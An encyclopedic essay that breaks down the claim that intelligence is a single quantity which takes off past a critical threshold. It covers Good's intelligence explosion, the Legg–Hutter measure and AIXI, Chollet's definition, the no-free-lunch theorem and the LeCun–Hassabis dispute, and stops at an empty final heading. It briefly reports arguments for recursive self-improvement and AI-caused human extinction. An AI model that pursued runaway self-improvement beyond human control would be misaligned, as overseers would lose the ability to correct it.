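# The idea that intelligence is one quantity that takes off at a critical mass

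## What the idea says and who holds it

Some writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) treats intelligence as a single quantity, rather like mass or temperature, that every mind has in some amount. On this picture, a machine with enough of it passes a critical point, becomes capable at nearly everything, and then goes on growing more capable without any limit that matters. Critics call the picture a myth, and many of the people they have in mind answer that they never relied on it. The two sides often argue as though a single proposition were at stake. There are at least four:

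1. The single-quantity claim: intelligence is one thing that every mind has more or less of, so one could rank all minds on one scale.
2. The formula claim: one formula defines intelligence, or one general method produces it.
3. The threshold claim: something changes abruptly once a system has enough intelligence.
4. The no-ceiling claim: past the threshold, capability has no practical limit.

Any of these claims could be true even if the others were false. Human height is one quantity, but nothing abrupt happens at any particular height, and people eventually stop growing. A city can grow explosively even though no single number fully describes it.

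Critics also call the picture Platonic. Plato held that abstract things such as beauty exist in their own right, and that particular objects share in them to different degrees. A Platonist about intelligence likewise thinks it is a real, abstract thing that a dolphin, a person and a chess program each have more or less of. The alternative is that "intelligence" is a useful name for a group of abilities, much as "the cost of living" is a useful name for a group of prices. Statisticians combine rents, food prices and fuel bills into an index, which is informative even though it measures nothing beyond those prices and would change if they were weighted differently. Someone can rank minds by an index of this kind without being a Platonist.

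### Some terms

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers that a computer adjusts automatically during training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules that programmers write by hand. Computing power is the amount of calculation available, and developers use it to train models and then to run them. They score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the term "weakly defined" in *Three Observations* (2025) and used it for AI that works at human level on increasingly complex problems "in many fields". The philosopher Susan Schneider describes a stricter standard, on which AGI must behave indistinguishably from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. A model that writes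 excellent software but misreads clock faces might meet Altman's definition and would fail the strict one. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find in *Unsocial Intelligence* that the definitions in circulation rest on incompatible values and assumptions. There is also a case for separating "general" from "human-level". The online essay *General intelligence* raises the possibility of a mind that is weaker than a human one but still highly general. If such a mind is possible, "reaching AGI" does not refer to a single point on a scale.

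Superintelligence is easier to define. The usual definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition depends less on intelligence being a single quantity than one might expect. If one system outperforms another in every domain, it ranks higher however one weights the domains. People need to agree on the weights only when each system does better than the other in some domains.

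### Good's argument

The best-known text that joins several of the claims is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British statistician and colleague of Alan Turing. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

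The passage takes up a few lines of a long paper that is mostly about memory, meaning and neural circuits. Good gave no formula for intelligence and did not write that the explosion would continue forever. He only partly treated intelligence as a single quantity, since he defined the machine by its activities, in the plural, and only afterwards wrote of "the intelligence of man" as something that machines could leave behind.

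Readers still find a single scale of intelligence in Good's argument, and his wording relies on one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, imagine a graph of the explosion with time on the horizontal axis and intelligence on the vertical. Unless intelligences can be put in order on the vertical axis, they argue, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, had already made this assumption explicit and then rebuilt the argument without it. His version needs only some narrower ability, perhaps programming, such that systems with more of it are proportionately better at building systems with still more of it.

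### Realists and pluralists

The dispute over the single scale stems from a disagreement about what the word "intelligence" refers to. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, sort AI researchers' assumptions into two conceptions. Intelligence realism is the view that intelligence is a single, universal capacity, measurable across all systems, while intelligence pluralism is the view that it is a set of diverse, context-dependent capacities with no universal measure. Each conception includes claims about what exists, what scientists can know, and how one can compare systems.

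| | Realism | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| What exists | One universal computational process, which constitutes intelligence in every system | Many processes, with no common measure between them |
| What scientists can know | They can discover the universal process | They can understand each process only within the environment and evolutionary history that shaped it |
| How systems compare | By how well each approximates the universal process | Comparison across systems is impossible or meaningless, for want of a shared standard |

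Realists and pluralists disagree even about how to describe the desert ant's navigation. The ant forages over featureless ground and gets home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled. The same method would do badly in a forest, where there are obstacles to avoid and landmarks to steer by. A pluralist concludes that the best method depends on the setting, so there is no universal best method for the ant to approximate. A realist replies that ants and people run different approximate solutions to one abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty. The pluralist answers that "path planning" is a description human observers impose on the ant's behaviour, and that the ant faces no such problem. More observations of ants would not settle this. Oldenburg and colleagues liken the two views to rival scientific paradigms in Thomas Kuhn's sense, frameworks that determine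 what counts as significant evidence.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a drawback. If every strategy that keeps a species alive counts as intelligent, the word stops distinguishing anything. A pluralist then has to compare systems by other properties, such as how efficiently each one works in its own environment.

Realists and pluralists read the same AI results differently. When larger models improve on many tasks at once, a realist sees them converging on a general capacity, while a pluralist sees developers getting better at benchmarks that people built around human skills. When a model fails at long-term planning, the realist suspects a missing component that further training might supply. The pluralist takes the failure as a sign that the model works differently from a human mind, which more training will not change. The paper's main example contrasts a 2023 report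 by Microsoft researchers, who described GPT-4 as an early and incomplete AGI, with a 2021 essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Mitchell warned against treating a narrow success as a first step towards general intelligence, and borrowed a comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards the Moon. The example is weakened by the fact that Mitchell wrote two years before GPT-4 and so was not interpreting the same results. The general point still holds, because an average over many tasks is one number whether or not one capacity lies behind it, so a rising average cannot show which view is right.

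Oldenburg and colleagues place researchers on a continuum rather than in two groups. Few researchers state their position, so Oldenburg and colleagues infer it from choices of method, such as whether the makers of a benchmark add up scores from law, medicine and mathematics into one total. Mixed positions can be coherent. For example, someone may believe in one universal process and still test models domain by domain because no universal test is feasible yet.

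Realism in this sense combines several commitments, including that intelligence is real and that it is a single thing. Oldenburg and colleagues grant that one could hold either of these without the other, but propose that the two go together in AI research. The Platonic view combines both. A full realist also believes in a universal process, which is more than a universal scale, and so accepts much of the formula claim as well as the single-quantity claim. Neither view settles whether anything abrupt happens as systems improve, or where the improvement stops.

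### Two different thresholds

The threshold claim has two versions that share little besides the word "threshold". The size threshold is the model or brain size at which general ability is supposed to appear. The self-improvement threshold is the point at which each improvement an AI makes to AI leads to at least one more of equal size.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone, discuss both in an online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* They argue for a size threshold by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is three or four times larger than a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts, with no extra module for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet humans, unlike chimpanzees, have been to the Moon.

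Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate threshold effects in general with a nuclear chain reaction, which closely fits the self-improvement version of the idea. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons. If on average fewer than one of these splits another atom, the reaction dies out, and if more than one does, it keeps growing. Adding a little uranium can move that average smoothly from just below one to just above it, which changes the outcome even though the individual neutrons are no different. They see the same kind of feedback loop in AIs that build smarter AIs, which build smarter ones in turn.

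The term "critical mass" comes from this second story and fits the first poorly, because nothing multiplies in the chimpanzee comparison and no ancestral ape redesigned its own brain. Evidence for one threshold is therefore not evidence for the other. If a model's scores jumped at a certain size, we still wouldn't know whether AI research done by AIs produces enough further improvement to keep itself going. Models could also improve smoothly with size and still reach the point where improvements lead to more improvements, perhaps through skill at AI research alone, while remaining poor at many other things. The consequences differ too. A developer whose model crosses a size threshold has one much more capable model, but the next one may take as much human work as before, whereas crossing the self-improvement threshold changes the pace of all later development.

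Good's paper contains a claim of each sort within a few lines. Besides arguing for the explosion, he guessed that if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This second claim is about what a bigger budget could buy and doesn't involve machines designing machines, so it could be wrong even if the explosion argument is right.

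### Who holds which claim

Few people assert all four claims outright. Altman comes close on two of them. In *Three Observations* he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that one can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and keep getting predictable gains. This treats intelligence as a single quantity with no ceiling in sight. It also describes nearly the opposite of a threshold, because a logarithmic curve never bends upwards: going from 10 units of resources to 100 adds as much intelligence as going from 100 to 1,000. Altman does expect acceleration in the economic value of intelligence, which he thinks grows far faster than intelligence itself.

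The forum essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* states the threshold claim in its boldest form: "A system is either an AGI, or it isn't, with nothing in-between." A commenter pointed out that even extremely simple systems meet one obvious candidate for the threshold, the ability to carry out any computation in principle. The reply was that general intelligence takes more, and arrives once a mind has accumulated "some critical mass" of rules of thumb and concepts to apply them to. A property that a system either has or lacks is not a quantity, so this version of the threshold claim fits badly with the single-quantity claim it usually accompanies.

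Yudkowsky and Soares are harder to place. They defend general intelligence as a meaningful concept, by which they mean versatility. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* gives the example that people have outflown the falcon and outdived the sperm whale without special instincts for either. They offer no formula for intelligence, and in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* they argue that AI can be dangerous without a precise definition, just as a forest fire can kill people who don't know chemistry. They think thresholds are likely but say that nobody knows where they are. They say their argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us, whether or not there are thresholds.

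Chalmers defends a version of the self-improvement argument but expects the laws of physics to impose limits, so he does not literally claim that intelligence has no ceiling. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving agents will quickly grow orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He names Chalmers and Bostrom as leading philosophical defenders of that view.

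Other critics attack all of the claims together. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) to answer a charge of Platonism made on Twitter, and denied that arguments for an intelligence explosion need Platonism. Defenders are partly to blame for the confusion, since they use "intelligence" to mean a score, a general ability and whatever an AI would improve in itself. But the claims call for different evidence. A proposed formula has to be assessed mathematically, while a single quantity should show up in how test scores vary together. Finding a size threshold requires comparing models of different sizes, and finding a self-improvement threshold requires measuring how much further progress each advance in AI research brings. The no-ceiling claim depends on what physics, computation and the wider world allow even a very capable system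 to do.

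## Intelligence defined by one formula

The best-developed formula for intelligence comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and concluded that most of them amounted to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically. The resulting Legg–Hutter measure gives any agent a score between 0 and 1.

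### How the measure works

An agent here is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever it interacts with. They take turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number. Rewards stand in for goals because a tester can't explain a task in words to an arbitrary machine, just as an experimenter can't explain a maze to a rat and uses food instead. The agent's score is

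$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could describe, with the total reward in each capped at 1.
- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. This length depends on which computer runs the program, so Legg and Hutter fix one, the reference machine.
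- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.

The score is a weighted average of how well the agent does across environments, with simple ones given the most weight. Environments can involve chance if a program can compute the probabilities. Legg and Hutter leave out the rest because they have no finite description and nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them.

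The weights need more defence. Infinitely many environments can't all count equally, so Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Suppose an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 next. The testers count 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, agents that expect simple patterns do well on average, even though they are sometimes wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the weights.

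Some of the resulting rankings are intuitive. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it excels in one environment with a small weight and is useless elsewhere. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter were much less sure about people. Because much of the human brain handles information from human sense organs, they wondered whether a person would score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms.

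### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises the Legg–Hutter measure is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, with the weights above as its starting probabilities. After each observation it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the environments that predicted the observation. It then calculates the expected future reward of every available course of action across all the remaining hypotheses, and takes the first step of the best one. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because an experiment that is likely to reveal how to get more reward already has a high expected reward.

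AIXI has the highest average score, but that doesn't make it the best agent in every environment. Bill Hibbard, another critic of the measure, gives the example of a self-driving car in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start out knowing nothing about roads, while Google's system starts out knowing a great deal.

No computer can run AIXI or calculate anyone's exact Legg–Hutter score. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, one would have to run every shorter program and check its output. Some of these programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of those. A shorter program that is still running might therefore still produce the right description, and there is no general way to rule this out. Even someone who knew K, the length of the shortest program,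 for every environment would have to calculate an infinite sum, and AIXI's planning would still require far too much computation to be practical.

Legg and Hutter accepted this, and called the measure a definition rather than a test. They compared it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians can check for many, and a definition that listed only today's checks would include sequences built to pass them. A practical test of intelligence might likewise sample environments at random and add up the agent's weighted rewards. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and acknowledged that building one is not straightforward because the measure can be computed only in the limit.

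### The choice of reference machine

The formula's incomputability matters more because the formula does not fix a single ranking of agents that tests could approximate. The ranking depends on the reference machine. Suppose we count only two environments, A and B. On one machine, the shortest program for A is 3 bits long and the shortest for B is 6 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that collects the full reward of 1 in A and nothing in B then scores higher than an agent that does the opposite. On another machine, where the lengths are swapped, the second agent scores higher.

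| | Agent that succeeds only in A | Agent that succeeds only in B |
|---|---|---|
| First machine (A: 3 bits, B: 6 bits) | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Second machine (A: 6 bits, B: 3 bits) | 1/64 | 1/8 |

The first agent is eight times as intelligent as the second on one machine and one-eighth as intelligent on the other, though neither agent has changed.

Any universal computer can imitate any other if given a translation program, so switching machines lengthens the shortest program for anything by at most the length of the translator. That constant is harmless for many purposes in the theory of computation, but this formula puts it in an exponent, so a 100-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter knew that switching machines could change the order of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines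 were simple, but they had no proof. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine.

Seven years later, Hutter helped to show how bad the problem is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) starts with any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a program could follow. It then constructs a reference machine that gives one environment nearly all the weight. This environment behaves just as AIXI would ordinarily expect the world to behave, as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, the environment gives no reward ever again. Leike and Hutter call an AIXI with these starting beliefs dogmatic.

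If the special environment has 99.9 per cent of the weight, departing from the policy can bring a reward only in the other 0.1 per cent of cases. Its expected value is therefore less than 0.001, and AIXI keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than that from obeying. It never finds out that it is wrong, because the special environment produces exactly the same observations as the ordinary ones for an agent that obeys. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If the policy gets every third digit right, the dogmatic AIXI earns a third of the available reward, while tossing a coin would earn half.

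An AIXI built on a dogmatic machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum Legg–Hutter intelligence on an ordinary machine. An ordinary AIXI can score close to 0 on some other machine where the best agents score close to 1. Any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores almost as high as any agent can on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory.

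A bad reference machine does less harm to a program that only predicts a sequence. The program receives the right answer after every guess, whatever it guessed, so it makes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent observes only the consequences of the actions it takes, and AIXI may never try the action that would correct its beliefs.

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. If two agents ever choose differently, some computable environment leads them to that choice, then gives the first agent full reward forever and the second none, and another environment does the reverse. Any ranking of agents over all computable environments therefore depends on how the environments are weighted. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids this problem because it covers only domains of interest to people,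 which are a tiny part of what a computer could simulate.

### Attempts at repair

One objection is that dogmatic machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily universal machines simulate each other, and found that the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. Someone still has to choose the standard machine, and the rule may not exclude dogmatic ones. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine whose AIXI abandons its policy only when the expected reward drops below about 0.001 can imitate the ordinary machine with about ten extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to include the policy's own program, which is very short for a policy like "do nothing".

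One can also repair the agent, as in BayesExp, which deliberately explores. Over time, its average performance approaches the best possible, whatever the reference machine. But it explores so much that it takes actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Its Legg–Hutter score also still depends on the reference machine, so improving the agent doesn't fix the measure.

More recent work has made little progress on the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and share it with others, notes that an AIXI with badly chosen weights may still never come to act optimally. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone could agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", an option people settle on because they expect others to. This would make scores comparable,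 just as agreeing on a basket of goods makes price indices comparable, but the choice of machine would still be a convention.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that lists Legg and Hutter among its authors, treats Legg–Hutter intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the top, but says its use of the score "is not literal". It grants that the choice of machine may cause problems in practice as well as in theory, and suggests as a possible remedy training systems on as much data from interesting sources as developers can collect. That is sensible engineering advice, but the weights would then come from the data instead of the formula, which was supposed to provide them.

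### Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky proposed a different definition of intelligence in 2008, "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in one's preferences, and it can be measured by how small a target the system hits. Hitting the best millionth of all possible outcomes takes about 20 bits of optimisation, since halving a range 20 times leaves roughly a millionth of it. "Efficient" means that the amount of optimisation is divided by the resources used, and "cross-domain" rules out systems that can do only one thing.

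The LessWrong Wiki, a reference site run by the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, presents this as close to the Legg–Hutter definition. But dividing by resources makes a large difference. AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score because that score ignores how much computation an agent uses, and it would do terribly on a measure that counted computation. Natural selection produced eyes and wings, but so slowly that Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards.

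The phrase separates intelligence from sheer results well enough, as Yudkowsky wanted, but it doesn't produce a number. That would require an exchange rate between time, energy and hardware, and a way to weight the domains. Choosing these brings back the problem of the reference machine in another form.

Yudkowsky has been wary of relying on precise formulations. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he argues that nobody understands the range of possible thinking algorithms well enough to expect precise calculations of how they would improve, and he prefers to define terms by pointing to examples. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, similarly adopts the informal Legg–Hutter definition. Critics who attack Yudkowsky for believing in a formula are therefore attacking something he uses as a rough guide.

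### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet starts from the complaint that skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can buy it. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, a system can become excellent at a task without being able to cope with anything new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, over some stated range of tasks. The full formula is long, but each task contributes roughly

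$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the simplest solution to the training examples falls short of a solution to the new situations that follow. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet expresses all three as fractions of the length of the shortest solution. Suppose two learners start with priors of 0.1 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with difficulty 0.8. If the first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.7, the first scores 0.8/0.4, or 2, and the second scores 0.8/0.8, or 1. By this formula, the first is twice as intelligent, although both are equally skilled at the task.

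Chollet's formula applies to the process that learns, not to the program it produces, such as one that plays chess or answers questions. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about AIXI, which is a learning algorithm. It is fair to compare AIXI with a language model's design and training procedure, but not with a model already trained on much of the internet. A finished model's benchmark scores don't directly measure intelligence in either sense.

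Chollet rejects the idea that the Legg–Hutter measure is universal. He thinks a measure makes sense only for a chosen range of tasks, that people must decide how much each task should count, and that the human range is the only one anyone can currently assess. He argues that people are general only within limits. They are very good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when asked for the longest route. He compares intelligence with physical fitness, which is real and can be tested, though a fit person would still be helpless on Venus.

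Chollet also disclaims any "one true" definition. He meant his to guide research and support a new benchmark, ARC, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such tests may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. The formula also shares a technical weakness with Legg and Hutter's. Chollet measures program lengths on a fixed universal computer, so his fractions can change with the choice of computer, especially for tasks with short solutions.

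### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics think that mathematics rules out any general method. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. The same holds for prediction. The smallest case uses Boolean functions of one bit, which take 0 or 1 as input and give 0 or 1 as output, so there are only four. A predictor sees f(0) for one of these functions, f, and has to guess f(1).

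| f(0) | f(1) | Guess "same as f(0)" | Guess "opposite of f(0)" | Guess "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 0 | 1 | wrong | right | right |
| 1 | 0 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1 | 1 | right | wrong | right |

Each rule is right in two cases out of four. No rule could do better, because whatever value f(0) has, two functions remain possible and they disagree about f(1). Larger functions are no easier to predict. If every function with ten input bits is equally likely, someone who has seen half of a function's outputs still knows nothing about the other half.

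The standard reply is that real problems aren't spread evenly like this. Suppose the two functions with constant output each turn up 40 per cent of the time and the other two 10 per cent each. Guessing "same as f(0)" is then right 80 per cent of the time, and guessing "opposite" 20 per cent. Chollet also makes this reply, noting that the tasks that matter in our universe, with its particular physical laws, are far from evenly spread over all possible tasks. There are about 10³⁰⁸ Boolean functions of ten bits, and nearly all of them are patternless lists of 1,024 answers that nobody would want to learn.

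I think of the theorem's lesson as a bill for assumptions: a learner that beats chance must assume something about the world.

The Legg–Hutter measure gives more weight to simple environments. This is an explicit assumption about the world, and it is why the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply to the measure. Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch result for a finite version in which the weights no longer favour simple environments. The reference machine determines which environments count as simple, so changing the machine changes the assumption, and choosing a dogmatic machine means making a very strange one.

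The theorem therefore leaves open how general a useful method can be. One learner might do well on nearly all the problems people care about if those problems share a lot of structure, but specialized learners will do better if they share little. Finding out which is the case requires evidence about actual problems and learners.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 this argument became a public dispute. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides. LeCun argues that people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

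Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains and today's large AI models come close to this. On chess, he found it more impressive that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all.

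LeCun and three colleagues replied at length the following February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny confusing the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that even if a brain could compute anything in principle, a real one has limited time, memory and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

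Both sides use standards that do little to settle the dispute. Hassabis's "in theory" is too easy to meet. A program that ran every possible program in parallel would eventually solve any task whose solutions it could check, but nobody would call it intelligent, because most tasks would take it longer than the age of the universe. The "minute fraction" in the rejoinder is too demanding, because almost all possible functions have no pattern to learn. A mind could fail at nearly all of them and still learn everything useful to anyone.

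Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument. They say that with a fixed amount of energy, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform one that spreads itself over many, and they cite AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. This argument is strongest when tasks compete for the same capacity and weaker when learning one task helps with another, which they acknowledge can happen. They also reject the Legg–Hutter definition as infeasible because no finite system could perform strongly in all computable environments. But a system can be scored on the measure without doing so.

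They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which means a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. As they note, this is close to Chollet's definition, except that they don't want to use human performance as the standard. They leave "useful" undefined and say that the choice makes little difference to their argument, but it would matter a good deal to a measurement, because two systems that adapt quickly to different tasks could swap ranks depending on which tasks count as useful.

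### What a formula can establish

A successful definition would specify what to build without explaining how to build it. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI with thermodynamics, which isn't enough on its own for an engineer to build a modern engine. Programs that approximate AIXI exist and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. Genewein and colleagues say the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, but they see a link between the two, because training a large model to predict text resembles a limited form of the prediction AIXI performs. They call the arguments for extending this link all the way to superintelligence incomplete and inconclusive.

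A formula for intelligence doesn't show that intelligence is a single thing, just as a cost-of-living index doesn't show that the cost of living is. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that adding up weighted rewards from different environments assumes a common scale for comparing those environments. An intelligence realist therefore can't use the Legg–Hutter measure as evidence for a common scale, because the formula assumes one.

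## The search for one recipe

The formula claim also has a practical version, in which one general method produces intelligence once it has enough data or computing power. Such a method could exist even if nobody ever agrees on a definition of intelligence, much as farmers bred better cattle for centuries without a theory of genetics.

### Three proposals

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil offered a "formula for intelligence" made up of three methods. A search program tries each possible move, then each possible reply, and so on. A neural network adjusts the connections between many simple units until it gives the right outputs. An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps the best. Kurzweil thought that these methods, combined and given enough computing power, could produce machine intelligence. In *How to Create a Mind*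 (2012), he came closer to a single method. He proposed that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, consists of about 300 million copies of one pattern recogniser arranged in a hierarchy. He modelled it with hidden Markov models, a statistical technique that speech recognition relied on at the time.

Neural networks soon replaced hidden Markov models in speech recognition, and today's language models owe little to Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex. His 1999 list has held up better. Neural networks are central to modern AI, DeepMind's Go programs combined them with search, and its AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a language model to propose changes to programs in an evolutionary loop. But Kurzweil didn't say how much of each method to use or how to combine them, and working that out took most of the effort.

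Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer did write down an equation, in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). They proposed that intelligent behaviour comes from a tendency to keep as many futures open as possible, and expressed this as a physical force:

$$F(X_0, \tau) = T_c \, \nabla_X S_c(X, \tau)\,\big|_{X_0}$$

- X₀ is the present state of the system, and τ is how far ahead it looks.
- S_c is the entropy of the paths the system could take from state X during that time. It is higher when there are more possible paths and when their probabilities are more even.
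- ∇ gives the direction in which this entropy increases fastest.
- T_c sets the strength of the force.

Suppose a system can move left, to a position with eight equally likely paths ahead, or right, to one with two. The entropy of equally likely paths is the natural logarithm of their number, in units of Boltzmann's constant. That is about 2.08 on the left and 0.69 on the right, so the force pushes the system left.

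Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated a few simple systems under this force. A particle in a box drifted to the centre, where the walls block the fewest paths. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it balanced. A disc too large to enter a tube used a smaller disc to knock loose a third disc inside the tube, and in another simulation two discs together pulled an object within reach. Nobody had programmed these goals, and Wissner-Gross presented the work in a TED talk as a new equation for intelligence.

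The equation leaves out a large part of the problem, which is how the system forecasts the paths open to it. The simulations made this forecast by running the known physics of a toy world, but an animal or robot in an unfamiliar place has to learn how that place works. Keeping options open is also a poor description of much sensible behaviour. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected in *The New Yorker* that an ape offered grapes or cucumber takes the grapes, and that people aren't being unintelligent when they marry. No major AI system came out of the proposal. A related quantity called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had introduced in 2005, is still used in research on how to make artificial agents explore.

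Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, made the boldest claim of the three in *The Master Algorithm* (2015). He hypothesized that a single learning algorithm could derive all knowledge from data. As evidence, he cited an experiment in which neuroscientists rerouted signals from a ferret's eyes to the part of its brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferret learned to see with it. This suggests that different areas of the cortex learn in a similar way, but not that their way of learning would work for everything.

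Domingos divided machine learning into five schools, based on logic, neural networks, evolution, probability and analogy, and argued that each had solved one part of the problem. His own candidate for a unified method built on Markov logic, which attaches a weight to each logical rule. If the rule "friends of smokers smoke" has a weight of 1.5, each additional exception makes a situation about 4.5 times less likely (e to the power 1.5), whereas in ordinary logic one exception refutes the rule. Domingos acknowledged that this wasn't yet the master algorithm. Language models then grew mostly out of one school, neural networks, without the unification he had sought. He continued the search in *Tensor Logic* (2025), which proposes a single kind of equation for expressing both neural networks and logical rules.

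### The bitter lesson

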